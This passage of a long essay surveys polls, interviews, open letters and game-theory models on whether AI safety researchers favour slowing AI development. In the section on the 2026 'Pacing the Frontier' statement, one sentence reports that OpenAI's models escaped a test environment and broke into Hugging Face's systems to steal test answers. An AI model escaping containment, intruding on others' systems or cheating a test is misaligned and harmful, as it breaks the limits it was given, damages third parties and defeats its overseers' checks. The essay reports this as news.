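A reader of the results raised a more serious objection, which was that somebody independent should have run the poll. Cotra had a lot of influence over grants in the field. She chose the 47 people herself, began her email by saying what she wanted to do, and could see who gave which answer. Anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason to be agreeable. Those who let her name them as respondents included Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, and Paul Christiano, her husband. (She disclosed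 the marriage, and barred a group within his organisation from applying for the money.)

Still, respondents who disliked the project could have said "no idea" without offending anyone, and only four people did. One of the four, Soares, also let Cotra publish his doubts under his own name. Most of the 47 probably did favour the project, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the one recorded.

Open Philanthropy had also commissioned a larger poll the year before. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 229 people who knew about AI governance how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, and 107 replied. Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request and restricts how readers may pass them on, so the field has learned less about its own opinions from them than from Cotra's smaller poll.

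### What companies should do

In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts on AGI safety and governance. Of the 51 who replied, about half worked at companies developing AGI. They rated 50 statements about what such companies should do, five of which concern pausing, pace or publication. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) gives the full counts.

| Companies should... | Agree | Disagree |
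|---|---|---|
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 47 of 51 | 2 |
| increase the computation used in their largest training runs only gradually | 41 of 51 | 2 |
| not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing ones | 21 of 37 | 6 |
| review research for potential harms before publishing it | 50 of 51 | 1 |
| not release powerful models openly unless they can show that it is safe enough | 43 of 51 | 7 |

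On average, 85% of the experts supported each of the 50 statements, so the 80% support for gradual scaling is slightly below average. A larger share of the experts disagreed with the rule against deploying much more capable models than with any other statement in the survey. It is also the only one of the five that would directly stop a company from releasing a product because it was too large an advance in capability.

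The pause was much more popular, but it applies only if a company finds "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Experts could agree with it whether they thought such capabilities were at least 20 years away or already here. Gradual scaling limits the size of each step but not how often companies take one. A company could satisfy the rule on publication by reviewing all its papers for harms and then publishing every one.

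Schuett and colleagues suspect that this abstract wording made respondents more likely to agree. They also did not say when companies should adopt the practices, so some respondents may have been thinking of the present and others of the last months before AGI.

Company staff were less enthusiastic about the pause than the other experts, rating it 1.36 on average on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.91. The comparison covered 50 statements and only 25 company staff and 22 others, so a gap of this size on one statement could well be chance. A real gap would not be surprising, since company staff would be the ones who had to stop work. They may also represent one company more than the industry, since 11 of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. Company staff have since become more outspoken about the pace of AI development.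 Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of these four companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help them prepare for a slowdown.

Schuett and colleagues chose experts partly from people they knew, and their sample overlaps with Cotra's. Muehlhauser and the philosopher Toby Ord are named as respondents in both, so the two surveys are not quite independent evidence of what senior people think. In both, respondents mostly wanted to know more about what models can do and to be ready to stop if those capabilities were alarming. Most of those who would pause under these conditions may not have thought it wrong to develop more capable models in the meantime.

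### A summit without a slowdown question

The most recent poll of senior people comes from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports the answers of 59 attendees who filled in a questionnaire that February and agreed to share the results. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and expected AGI by 2033.

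The organisers asked which risks and which kinds of work should get more resources, but did not offer a slowdown as an option. One respondent added it, writing that a slowdown, pause or moratorium should be its own category and get "much more" resources. They thought this would be very hard to achieve, but that every plan for going ahead at full speed looked fragile. We cannot tell how many others would have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.

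Attendees could choose up to three of 14 kinds of work as most needing significantly more resources. Only 15% of them, about nine people, chose technical safety research, which came tenth. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Some who chose advocacy may have wanted to campaign for a slowdown, but others may have had safety standards or public awareness in mind.

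Technical research may have scored low because respondents thought it already had plenty of resources, as the question was about where extra resources would matter most. The low score need not mean that leaders fear spillover, which none of the published comments mentions. One attendee remarked that most AI safety fellowships work as internship programmes for the AI companies, "which is fine", though the field should be doing more than that. The attendee seemed relaxed about sending young researchers to the companies that are building AGI.

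Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to describing the attendees as the field's leaders. He thought the organisers had picked people who shared an outlook common in effective altruism and at two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, and that this group accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The organisers had also recommended essays by prominent members of the group before some attendees answered the questions. He thought that polling the attendees afterwards and announcing that leaders agree mostly amplifies views that are already prominent.

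One organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but doubted that the essays had made much difference, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them and many would already have thought about the questions. The organiser also saw a wide range of opinion in the results.

Another commenter thought this reply missed the point, since many people who care about existential risk belong to other groups. The commenter's examples included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning, and Anthropic, whose staff the commenter described as more favourable to racing. An attendee estimated that about half of the listed groups were decently represented. More people from Pause AI would presumably have raised the sample's support for a slowdown, and more from Anthropic would have lowered it, so it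 is hard to say which way the gaps bias the results.

CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* gives a clearer example of how much the choice of panel can matter. On a scale from −5 to 5, 14 researchers and a larger number of forum readers rated the claim that work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important at the margin than work on existential risk. The researchers averaged +1.2 and the forum readers −1.2, so experts and amateurs appear to disagree.

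But a reader, Howie Lempel, pointed out that about five of the 14 panelists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, and that at least two more had a particular interest in suffering. CaML agreed that the panel leaned that way. If those seven averaged +3.5, the other seven must have averaged −1.1, almost the same as the forum. If CaML had chosen seven different people instead of those with these interests, it might have reported that researchers and forum readers agreed.

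## What individuals argue in interviews, anonymous advice and forum posts

Polls rarely record the reasons for people's opinions. The widest range of reasons for and against working on capabilities comes from anonymous advice that 80,000 Hours published in October 2022. The organization asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that also advances capabilities. Eleven replied, and it published their answers in full.

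### Eleven anonymous answers

The table sorts the experts by the advice each would give a reader they know nothing else about. Those "opposed by default" would advise against such work unless the reader had a special reason to do it. Those "broadly in favour" would advise going ahead, perhaps with precautions. The middle row contains those whose advice depends on the job or the person.

| Position | Experts | Example of their advice |
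|---|---|---|
| Opposed by default | 3, 5, 7, 9 | Don't advance capabilities, and if you have to, do it in private |
| Depends on the work or the person | 2, 4, 6, 11 | Don't make large models cheaper to train, but don't worry about student projects |
| Broadly in favour | 1, 8, 10 | Take the job if you will learn a lot, and speak up when the company worries you |

Some of these placements are debatable. Expert 7 wrote only one sentence, saying that some capabilities research is worth doing but that people should be sceptical by default. Expert 11 approves of capabilities work at a large company if the employee builds trust between rival companies, but tells anyone who can't judge whether they are doing so to avoid capabilities research altogether. Moving Expert 7 to the middle row and Expert 11 to the bottom one would change the count from 4, 4 and 3 to 3, 4 and 4.

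Neither count is more than weak evidence of opinion across the field, because 80,000 Hours chose people it knew to have a range of views. It would probably have received mixed answers even if nine-tenths of safety researchers were on one side. The collection shows which reasons informed people find persuasive, but not how common each reason is.

Although the experts can sound very far apart, most of their disagreement is about how much harm one employee does and what could make up for it. Expert 5 says of research results, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Expert 9 calls people who speed AI up for the sake of safety "extremely irresponsible". Expert 10 thinks that effective altruists "generally overfocus on the badness of speeding capabilities", but still thinks that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else equal. Expert 1 wishes AI companies would slow down a little. Even Expert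 8, probably the most relaxed of the 11, wants funders and large companies to consider whether their money advances safety more than capabilities.

### Lost time

The main argument against capabilities work is that it leaves less time for safety research, some of which cannot go faster however many people join in. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares imagines that making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of those years, working in parallel for five years at a time. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI were 26 years away, researchers who started now would finish with a year to spare. If somebody brought it forward by two years, they would not finish in time, even if the field hired thousands more people.

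Soares uses the example against people who say that their research advances alignment more than capabilities. They could be right and still do harm if they speed up the 900 person-years of work that anyone could have done later and leave less time for the 100 that can't be hurried.

One reply is that most of the useful work can't start yet. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous. If so, losing a year now matters little. Expert 3 agrees that some problems will become easier then, but thinks that others will still take years. The value of a year now therefore depends on whether people can already work on any of these slow problems, and Expert 3 admits that few people can tell which ones. One commenter told Soares that with so little evidence, people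 can reach any conclusion they like, and will tend to conclude that their own work does good.

Extra time is also useful for things other than research. Katja Grace, who also led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that governments and public opinion can change a lot in a year, as opinion did in February 2020. Her argument doesn't depend on Soares's 25-year problems, so people who doubt that those problems exist can still value delay.

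### One person among thousands

Expert 8 replies that one person hardly changes the date of AGI. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher increases the total by 1/6,000.

Each additional capabilities researcher leaves slightly less time for safety research before AGI arrives. If AGI is ten years away, and progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, of whom there are 6,000, then one more average researcher brings AGI forward by 10/6,000 of a year, or about 15 hours. With 400 safety researchers, that means losing 400 × 10/6,000 = 0.67 person-years of safety work. Someone who spent the decade on capabilities would therefore have to contribute the equivalent of eight months of safety research to break even, for example by using what they learned or by changing how their company behaves.

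The argument can hold even if many people use it. If 600 people did, they would bring AGI forward by a year and the field would lose 400 person-years, or eight months per person. The total effect would still be positive if each of them did more than eight months' worth of good. The argument fails if they overestimate the good they do, or if the years lost are worth more than the average year, as in Soares's example.

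The argument also fails for exceptional people. Expert 9 thinks that talent in AI is so concentrated that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large share of progress. Someone 100 times as productive as the average author would deprive the world of 67 person-years of safety research over the decade, which is very hard to make up for. Expert 8 says that the argument doesn't apply to funders and large companies either. Expert 3 adds that every safety-minded person who takes such a job also does indirect harm by weakening the example set by those who refuse.

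### Avoiding a jump later

Some people argue that progress now makes later progress safer. Suppose AGI requires a training run that costs $10 billion. If the largest run so far cost $5 billion, companies need only double their spending to reach AGI, and researchers will already have studied a model almost as capable. If restraint had kept the largest run at $100 million, a company that changed its mind could increase its spending a hundredfold and skip every model in between. Expert 6 calls the gap between what companies spend and what they could spend a "spending overhang", and Christiano gives it as one reason not to hold back useful work.

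But Expert 6 also sees limits to the benefit. Companies that spend more on large models will probably also make discoveries that bring AGI closer. Safety research doesn't always need the most capable models, and the field is growing anyway, so it would be better prepared for a later jump than for an early one. The argument also depends on the supply of chips growing at its own pace, but manufacturers build more when AI companies buy more, so spending now could make the eventual jump larger. Grace thinks the argument could go either way and knows of no decisive analysis.

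### Skills, influence and changed minds

People who favour taking capabilities jobs mostly stress what employees gain from them. Expert 1 thinks a junior employee learns enough to outweigh the harm they do, even on fairly pessimistic views of capabilities research. This argument doesn't extend to senior jobs such as raising money for an AI company or publicising its results, which advance capabilities a lot and teach little that is useful for safety. Expert 10 advises employees to spend at least 95% of their time doing the job well and the rest questioning the company's decisions, because managers listen more to good performers.

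Expert 11 says an employee does enough good to justify the job if, without deceiving anyone, they make one major company think another is 1% less likely to betray it after building transformative AI first. Improving trust by 0.1% might be too little. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this, and few junior engineers could expect to reach 1%.

Grace is sceptical about influence for a different reason. She argues that if superhuman AI will pursue its own goals whoever builds it, the good intentions of the people who switch it on matter little. She would still "pay a lot to be in the room to try". Expert 4 notes that shorter timelines also leave people less time to reach influential positions. An employee who is good at capabilities research therefore reduces their own time to reach one.

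Their views may have changed by then. Expert 4 would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there, came to admire the technology and ended up thinking the risks were overblown, without hearing any argument that would have convinced them before they joined. Expert 1 has noticed that people at these companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and attributes much of this to wishful thinking and conformity. The suggested precautions are to keep friends who worry about AI, to spend part of one's career elsewhere and to avoid depending on the salary.

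The pattern Expert 1 noticed has other possible explanations. Optimists may be more willing to join, or employees may learn something about the models that gives them good reason to worry less. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask the same people about AI risk before they joined and again a few years later. If Expert 1 is right, a norm against capabilities work would weaken with each person who broke it, because that person would come to see less wrong with the work.

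### When the safety research is the capabilities research

Expert 2 objects to a message then common among effective altruists, that people should work only on the purer kinds of safety research, and argues that a complete solution will also need the kinds that improve capabilities. Expert 8 goes further, and thinks the distinction between safety and capabilities research is often too blurred to guide anyone's choices. Making models more robust, for example, can improve both safety and capabilities. Even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of worse problems or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

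Expert 9 replies that much of the best alignment research has implications for capabilities, but that capabilities research rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident. Expert 6 would replace the two categories with a test of whether a project removes an obstacle to AGI, such as the cost of training large models that understand the world. By that test, most academic machine learning is harmless, and so is much of the work that makes existing models more useful.

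### Did training on human feedback do more harm than good?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, is the most disputed case. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought training an AI on people's judgements was the simplest plausible way to align it. This breaks down when people can't understand what the AI is doing, so he wanted to develop methods in which AI systems help people judge, for instance by debating each other. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical. He hoped showing that it could work would lead people to tackle the harder problems.

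Christiano's "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, though not in the top ten. He thinks the work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it and brought powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3% of three years is about three days).

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka argued that the effect was far larger. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He guessed that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano guessed that the release as a whole had brought it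 forward by one to four weeks. He attributed most of the impact to a free and convenient chat window and to the public's surprise at how good the underlying models already were. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became hostile to some users. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF could not produce a product fit to sell. But he was guessing about the training from outside the company, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, so Sydney is weak evidence for either side.

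Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner makes a difference even if it was bound to happen, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. Both answers seem right, but doing something sooner can also bring the harm sooner. His defence therefore works only if the research brought forward the benefits but not the commercial effects. He believed this was roughly what happened, because his team did the research before it mattered commercially and others would have caught up by the time it did. Habryka pointed out that when ChatGPT came out, the only other company he knew of with a comparable training process was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

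Christiano conceded that he had expected the next steps after RLHF, such as debate, to start working with fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. Alignment researchers could therefore have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. This removes much of the benefit that was supposed to justify starting early, though it doesn't show that RLHF did more harm than good.

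In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, broadens the dispute into a general argument against alignment research. He thinks alignment makes AI acceptable to customers, governments and the press, and so attracts the money that makes it more powerful. He fears what people could do with superintelligent AI even if it always obeyed them, such as designing a virus that could kill most of humanity. Alignment doesn't prevent this, because armies and criminals can remove a model's safeguards or build models without any. In Nielsen's view, many alignment researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He would rather people strengthened governments and society's defences.

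Nielsen accepts that alignment reduces some risks. People who mainly fear that AI will escape human control need not abandon alignment because of his argument, since better government alone would not make a superintelligence obey. His argument is strongest against methods that work well enough to sell products but not well enough to control much more capable systems. Many of Christiano's critics thought RLHF was such a method.

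### Supporting the companies, or asking them to stop

The 17 people McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 were arguing about the movement as a whole. The safety research organisation FAR AI published the results. Five interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, all of which had founders who were worried about AI safety to some degree. One of the 17, Daniel Filan, said that if people deeply concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, we might suspect something had gone wrong. Three interviewees thought safety researchers were too close to the companies, where their jobs give them an interest in winning the race and their contracts limit what they can say.

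Three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. Nora Belrose's case against it has three parts:

- Researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models.
- Progress would be more abrupt once the pause ended.
- Capabilities research would move to places with looser rules.

McLean did not raise every topic with every person, so "five respondents" means that at least five held the view and thought it worth mentioning. The other 12 did not necessarily support the companies. He also asked specifically about mistakes, which was more likely to draw out criticism than approval. Jamie Bernardi did volunteer, in OpenAI's favour, that ChatGPT had made politicians take AI seriously.

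The two complaints are compatible. Someone could regret that safety-minded people founded AI companies and also think that a pause would backfire now that the companies exist. That person would accept a norm against starting the race but reject a pause, the most direct way to stop it. McLean doesn't report how many people held both views.

### From not helping to asking governments to stop

Grace thought this combination was typical in 2022. In her experience, people worried about extinction from AI mostly agreed that they should not actively speed AI up, but dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. She saw a double standard, because the same people spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence, which is hardly an easier task. She was writing from what she calls a "one-person window", so her testimony supports the existence of a norm against speeding AI up in her part of the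 community, but does not show how widespread it was.

She took most seriously the objection that careful developers who slowed down would lose to reckless ones, and she answered it with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build a dangerous AI, and a player who builds gives up one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything they have, ten units each. If they survive and only one of them has built, the builder takes the other's ten units. The table gives your average payoff.

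| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

At this level of risk, you do best by copying the other player, but that depends on the chance of disaster, p. Building alone earns you 9 − 20p, which is negative once p exceeds 45%. If the other player is building, you do better by joining in unless p exceeds 90%. So whatever the other player does, you do best to build when p is below 45% and not to build when it is above 90%. In between, you do best to copy them. If disaster meant losing 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall to about 8% and the upper one would stay at 90%.

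Grace made up the payoffs and doesn't claim they describe real companies. But over much of the range, the players would hold back if they could trust each other to do the same. This is the kind of conditional preference that Bicchieri describes, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Since then, part of the community has gone from refusing to help to demanding that everyone stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on alignment research, and in *The Problem* it calls on governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at over 90%.

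In 2026 PauseAI US, a campaign group, trained volunteers in Washington to ask members of Congress for a global treaty halting frontier AI development. Its organisers told the volunteers that the group does not work with AI companies and cautiously supports some technical safety work. One attendee thought the group was cautious because it sees some work labelled as safety as really capabilities research, and some as too dependent on the companies for computing power and access to models. On this view, people employed as safety researchers can still break the norm against speeding up capabilities.

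A critic found it absurd to be merely cautious about alignment research when so many people are happy to build AGI with no thought for safety. He argued that individuals who leave the field can only slow AI development, because developers who see no danger will carry on and computing power keeps getting cheaper. He thought only an international agreement could stop AI development, and that in the meantime the world needs all the alignment research it can get.

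He is right that refusing to help is not a pause, but slowing AI down could still be worthwhile. If a tenth of all capabilities researchers left and nobody replaced them, ten years of progress would take about 11. In practice companies would replace many of them, so the delay would be shorter. Researchers can also abstain from capabilities work and campaign for a treaty at the same time. The attendee who defended PauseAI's caution supported many kinds of alignment research, including most interpretability. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much capabilities spillover to accept until there is a treaty.

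Other safety researchers have moved in the opposite direction, and some now want to speed up particular abilities, such as philosophical reasoning, so that AI systems can do more of the alignment research. They argue that companies already push so hard on general capabilities that a little spillover from this work will hardly matter. Opponents reply that the same abilities would help AI systems do capabilities research, and that nobody should hand alignment over to systems that are not yet trustworthy.

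## Open letters and staff statements on slowing AI

Everyone who signs an open letter publicly accepts the same text and can't qualify it as they could in an interview. Some signers may want something much stronger or much weaker than what they signed.

### Letters before 2026

In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who work on AI safety, signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not, writing in TIME that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, so a missing signature does not necessarily mean that a researcher opposed slowing AI.

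The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published that May, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it did not commit anyone to a view on how fast AI should be developed, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. TIME reported then that no Meta employees had signed.

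In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand than before, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. This breadth makes the list a poor guide to what safety researchers think. If all of the roughly 1,100 people then working in AI safety had signed, they would have made up about 2% of the names. Safety researchers at frontier companies also had a particular reason not to sign, since signing meant asking governments to ban what their employers were trying to build.

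### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a statement on slowing AI. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to a test.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control. They argue that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But they say competition discourages every company and country from slowing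 down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow them all together.

The signatories ask for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown now. They name no date or capability level at which a slowdown should begin, and they do not promise to change their own work. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to don't want a pause. News coverage will have given some readers a different impression. ABC7, a Los Angeles station, ran a CNN report on its website under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

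A later proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), suggests what such a tool might look like. Each company would log all its computing jobs, sort them into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown. With one, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. Dean and Larsen think that companies could cheat the basic version but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

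The wording left room for people who disagree about almost everything else. Four of the signatories from OpenAI illustrate the range:

- Leo Gao thinks companies and countries must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive.
- Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.
- Dean Ball does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan.
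- Vie McCoy is not in favour of stopping, and promised accelerationist followers to fight against a permanent pause.

Counting all four as supporters of a slowdown would be a mistake, although all four want to make one possible.

### Who signed

The list had 1,134 names on the first day, 1,171 in a copy from the following day, 1,273 on 30 July according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it in early August. It grew by only 17% after the first day, so the organisers had probably reached most of the people willing to sign before they published it.

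The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders also signed. Other signatories lead safety work, such as Anca Dragan at Google, Saachi Jain at OpenAI and Summer Yue at Meta. Many well-known safety researchers signed too, including Jan Leike, Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. Meta staff, absent in 2023, made up 62 of the first day's signatories.

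Many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave job titles that have nothing to do with safety, according to a plain-text copy of the statement (akrolsmir, 2026). They include recruiters, salespeople, OpenAI's chief research officer and the lead of its pretraining systems, whose job is to help train larger models. If the statement were a rule against capabilities research, these people would be condemning their own work. Geoff Penington, another signatory at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and "right now I kind of wish it was harder". He seems to regret how fast his field is moving, but he did not say he would stop looking for improvements.

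The signatories are a small minority of company staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures on the first evening by its headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
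| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatories by searching the page for each company's name, which counts a person twice if the name also appears in their job title. The last row compares signatories from all of Google with the headcount of Google DeepMind alone, so the true share is lower than 1.9%.

About 96% of staff at the three companies had not signed the statement, but this doesn't show how many opposed it. Some had presumably not heard of it, and others may avoid all petitions. Mowshowitz thinks far more than 4% of the most prominent people signed. The same is probably true of safety researchers, but nobody has published the headcount of safety staff needed to calculate the share who signed. The list also leaves out safety researchers at universities and non-profits, because only employees of AI companies could sign.

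### What a signature costs

Signing a statement can carry little risk for employees when their employer approves of it. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the staff statement on the day it appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN.

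A signature can be stronger evidence of an employee's views when signing puts their job at risk. Suppose 10% of employees who want a slowdown sign a statement that their employer likes, and so do 5% of those who don't want one. A signature would then double the odds that the signer wants a slowdown. If signing endangered their jobs, the figures might fall to 2% and 0.1%. Far fewer people would sign, but each signature would multiply the odds by 20.

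In February 2026, staff at OpenAI and Google took a greater risk by signing a petition against the use of their own companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight (Lee, 2026). They were warning their employers against one kind of business with the Pentagon. There is no comparable list of staff who oppose their employer's next training run.

On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", or 24%, kept their names off the public list. They may have worried about their careers or about abuse from strangers, or may just dislike publicity. The organisers still recorded their employers, and the unnamed signatories include staff of Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed.

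The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed, and lowest at Google, which had not endorsed the statement. Approval from company leaders may have encouraged employees to sign. Anthropic may also have more worried employees to begin with, since some safety researchers choose to work there because of its attention to risk. These figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

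### Criticism from people who want more

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but argued, clause by clause, that it plays down the danger. It begins by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares thought this an odd way to describe a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others who put it above 90%. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it this way.

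He also objected that the public could take "emerging risks" to mean the recent break-in at Hugging Face, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity. He saw little use in security measures or oversight once AI systems begin to improve themselves in earnest. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was better, and that the word "may" should have made it safe to sign. But he thought many fewer people would have signed a statement containing the word "stop". In his view, the organisers had said as much as they could without losing important signatories, and were right to leave the risks ambiguous. He also defended the passage on security and oversight, arguing that such measures are necessary even if they aren't sufficient.

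If Mowshowitz is right, noticeably fewer people would have signed a clear request for the power to stop AI development, so the 1,324 signatures overstate support for that power. Nobody knows by how much, because the organisers published only one version.

Another complaint was that the statement would achieve nothing. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023. This one was meant to change the policy of a government that dislikes giving power to international bodies, and the reader compared it to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that they know they don't understand AI well, and that credible public statements make it easier for them to justify acting.

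At least some politicians took up the employees' demand. In a text that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. This went further than the employees' demand because the companies would have to act before the federal government did. Schulman had made a similar suggestion when he signed, saying he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily.

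### Why people can sign and go on building

Someone can call for a way to slow AI and then go back to work on the next model without being hypocritical. The table below shows invented payoffs for two companies that each choose whether to slow down or race, with company A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better to slow if B slows (4 rather than 3) and to race if B races (2 rather than 0), and the same is true for B. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player wants to cooperate as long as it is sure the other will. Two companies in this position could both sincerely want a slowdown and still race for years.

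If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

Axios describes the companies' position as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but the statement's wording also fits an assurance game, because slowing down alone is a bad idea in both. Which game the companies are in affects which tools would work. In an assurance game, they need only a trustworthy way to check that the others have slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that could see its rival slowing down would race, so somebody would also have to punish companies that race.

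Even in the assurance game, A has to be fairly sure that B will slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so slowing is better only when q is above two-thirds. That threshold is harder to reach with more companies. If one racer among five is enough to spoil a slowdown, and each of the four companies other than A has an independent 90% chance of slowing, the chance that all four do is 0.9^4, or about 66%, just below the two-thirds A needs.

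A signature does little to assure a company that its rival will slow down. A company that intends to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival slows and 2 if the rival doesn't, so, like a sincere company, it wants its rival to believe that a slowdown is coming. Both kinds of company would therefore endorse the statement, so the request for tools to verify a slowdown matters more than the endorsements.

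The statement may still have changed employees' beliefs about one another. Schulman signed partly because he thought it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. AE Studio had found that alignment researchers misjudged their colleagues' views, and a worried engineer can now look up hundreds of colleagues who share at least some of the worry. But a norm requires people to expect their colleagues to hold back, not just to know that they want the option of a slowdown. None of the signatories promised to stop work, even on the condition that enough others did. Lena, the hypothetical researcher who would welcome a treaty, could sign and keep doing the same work.

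### OpenAI's pauses

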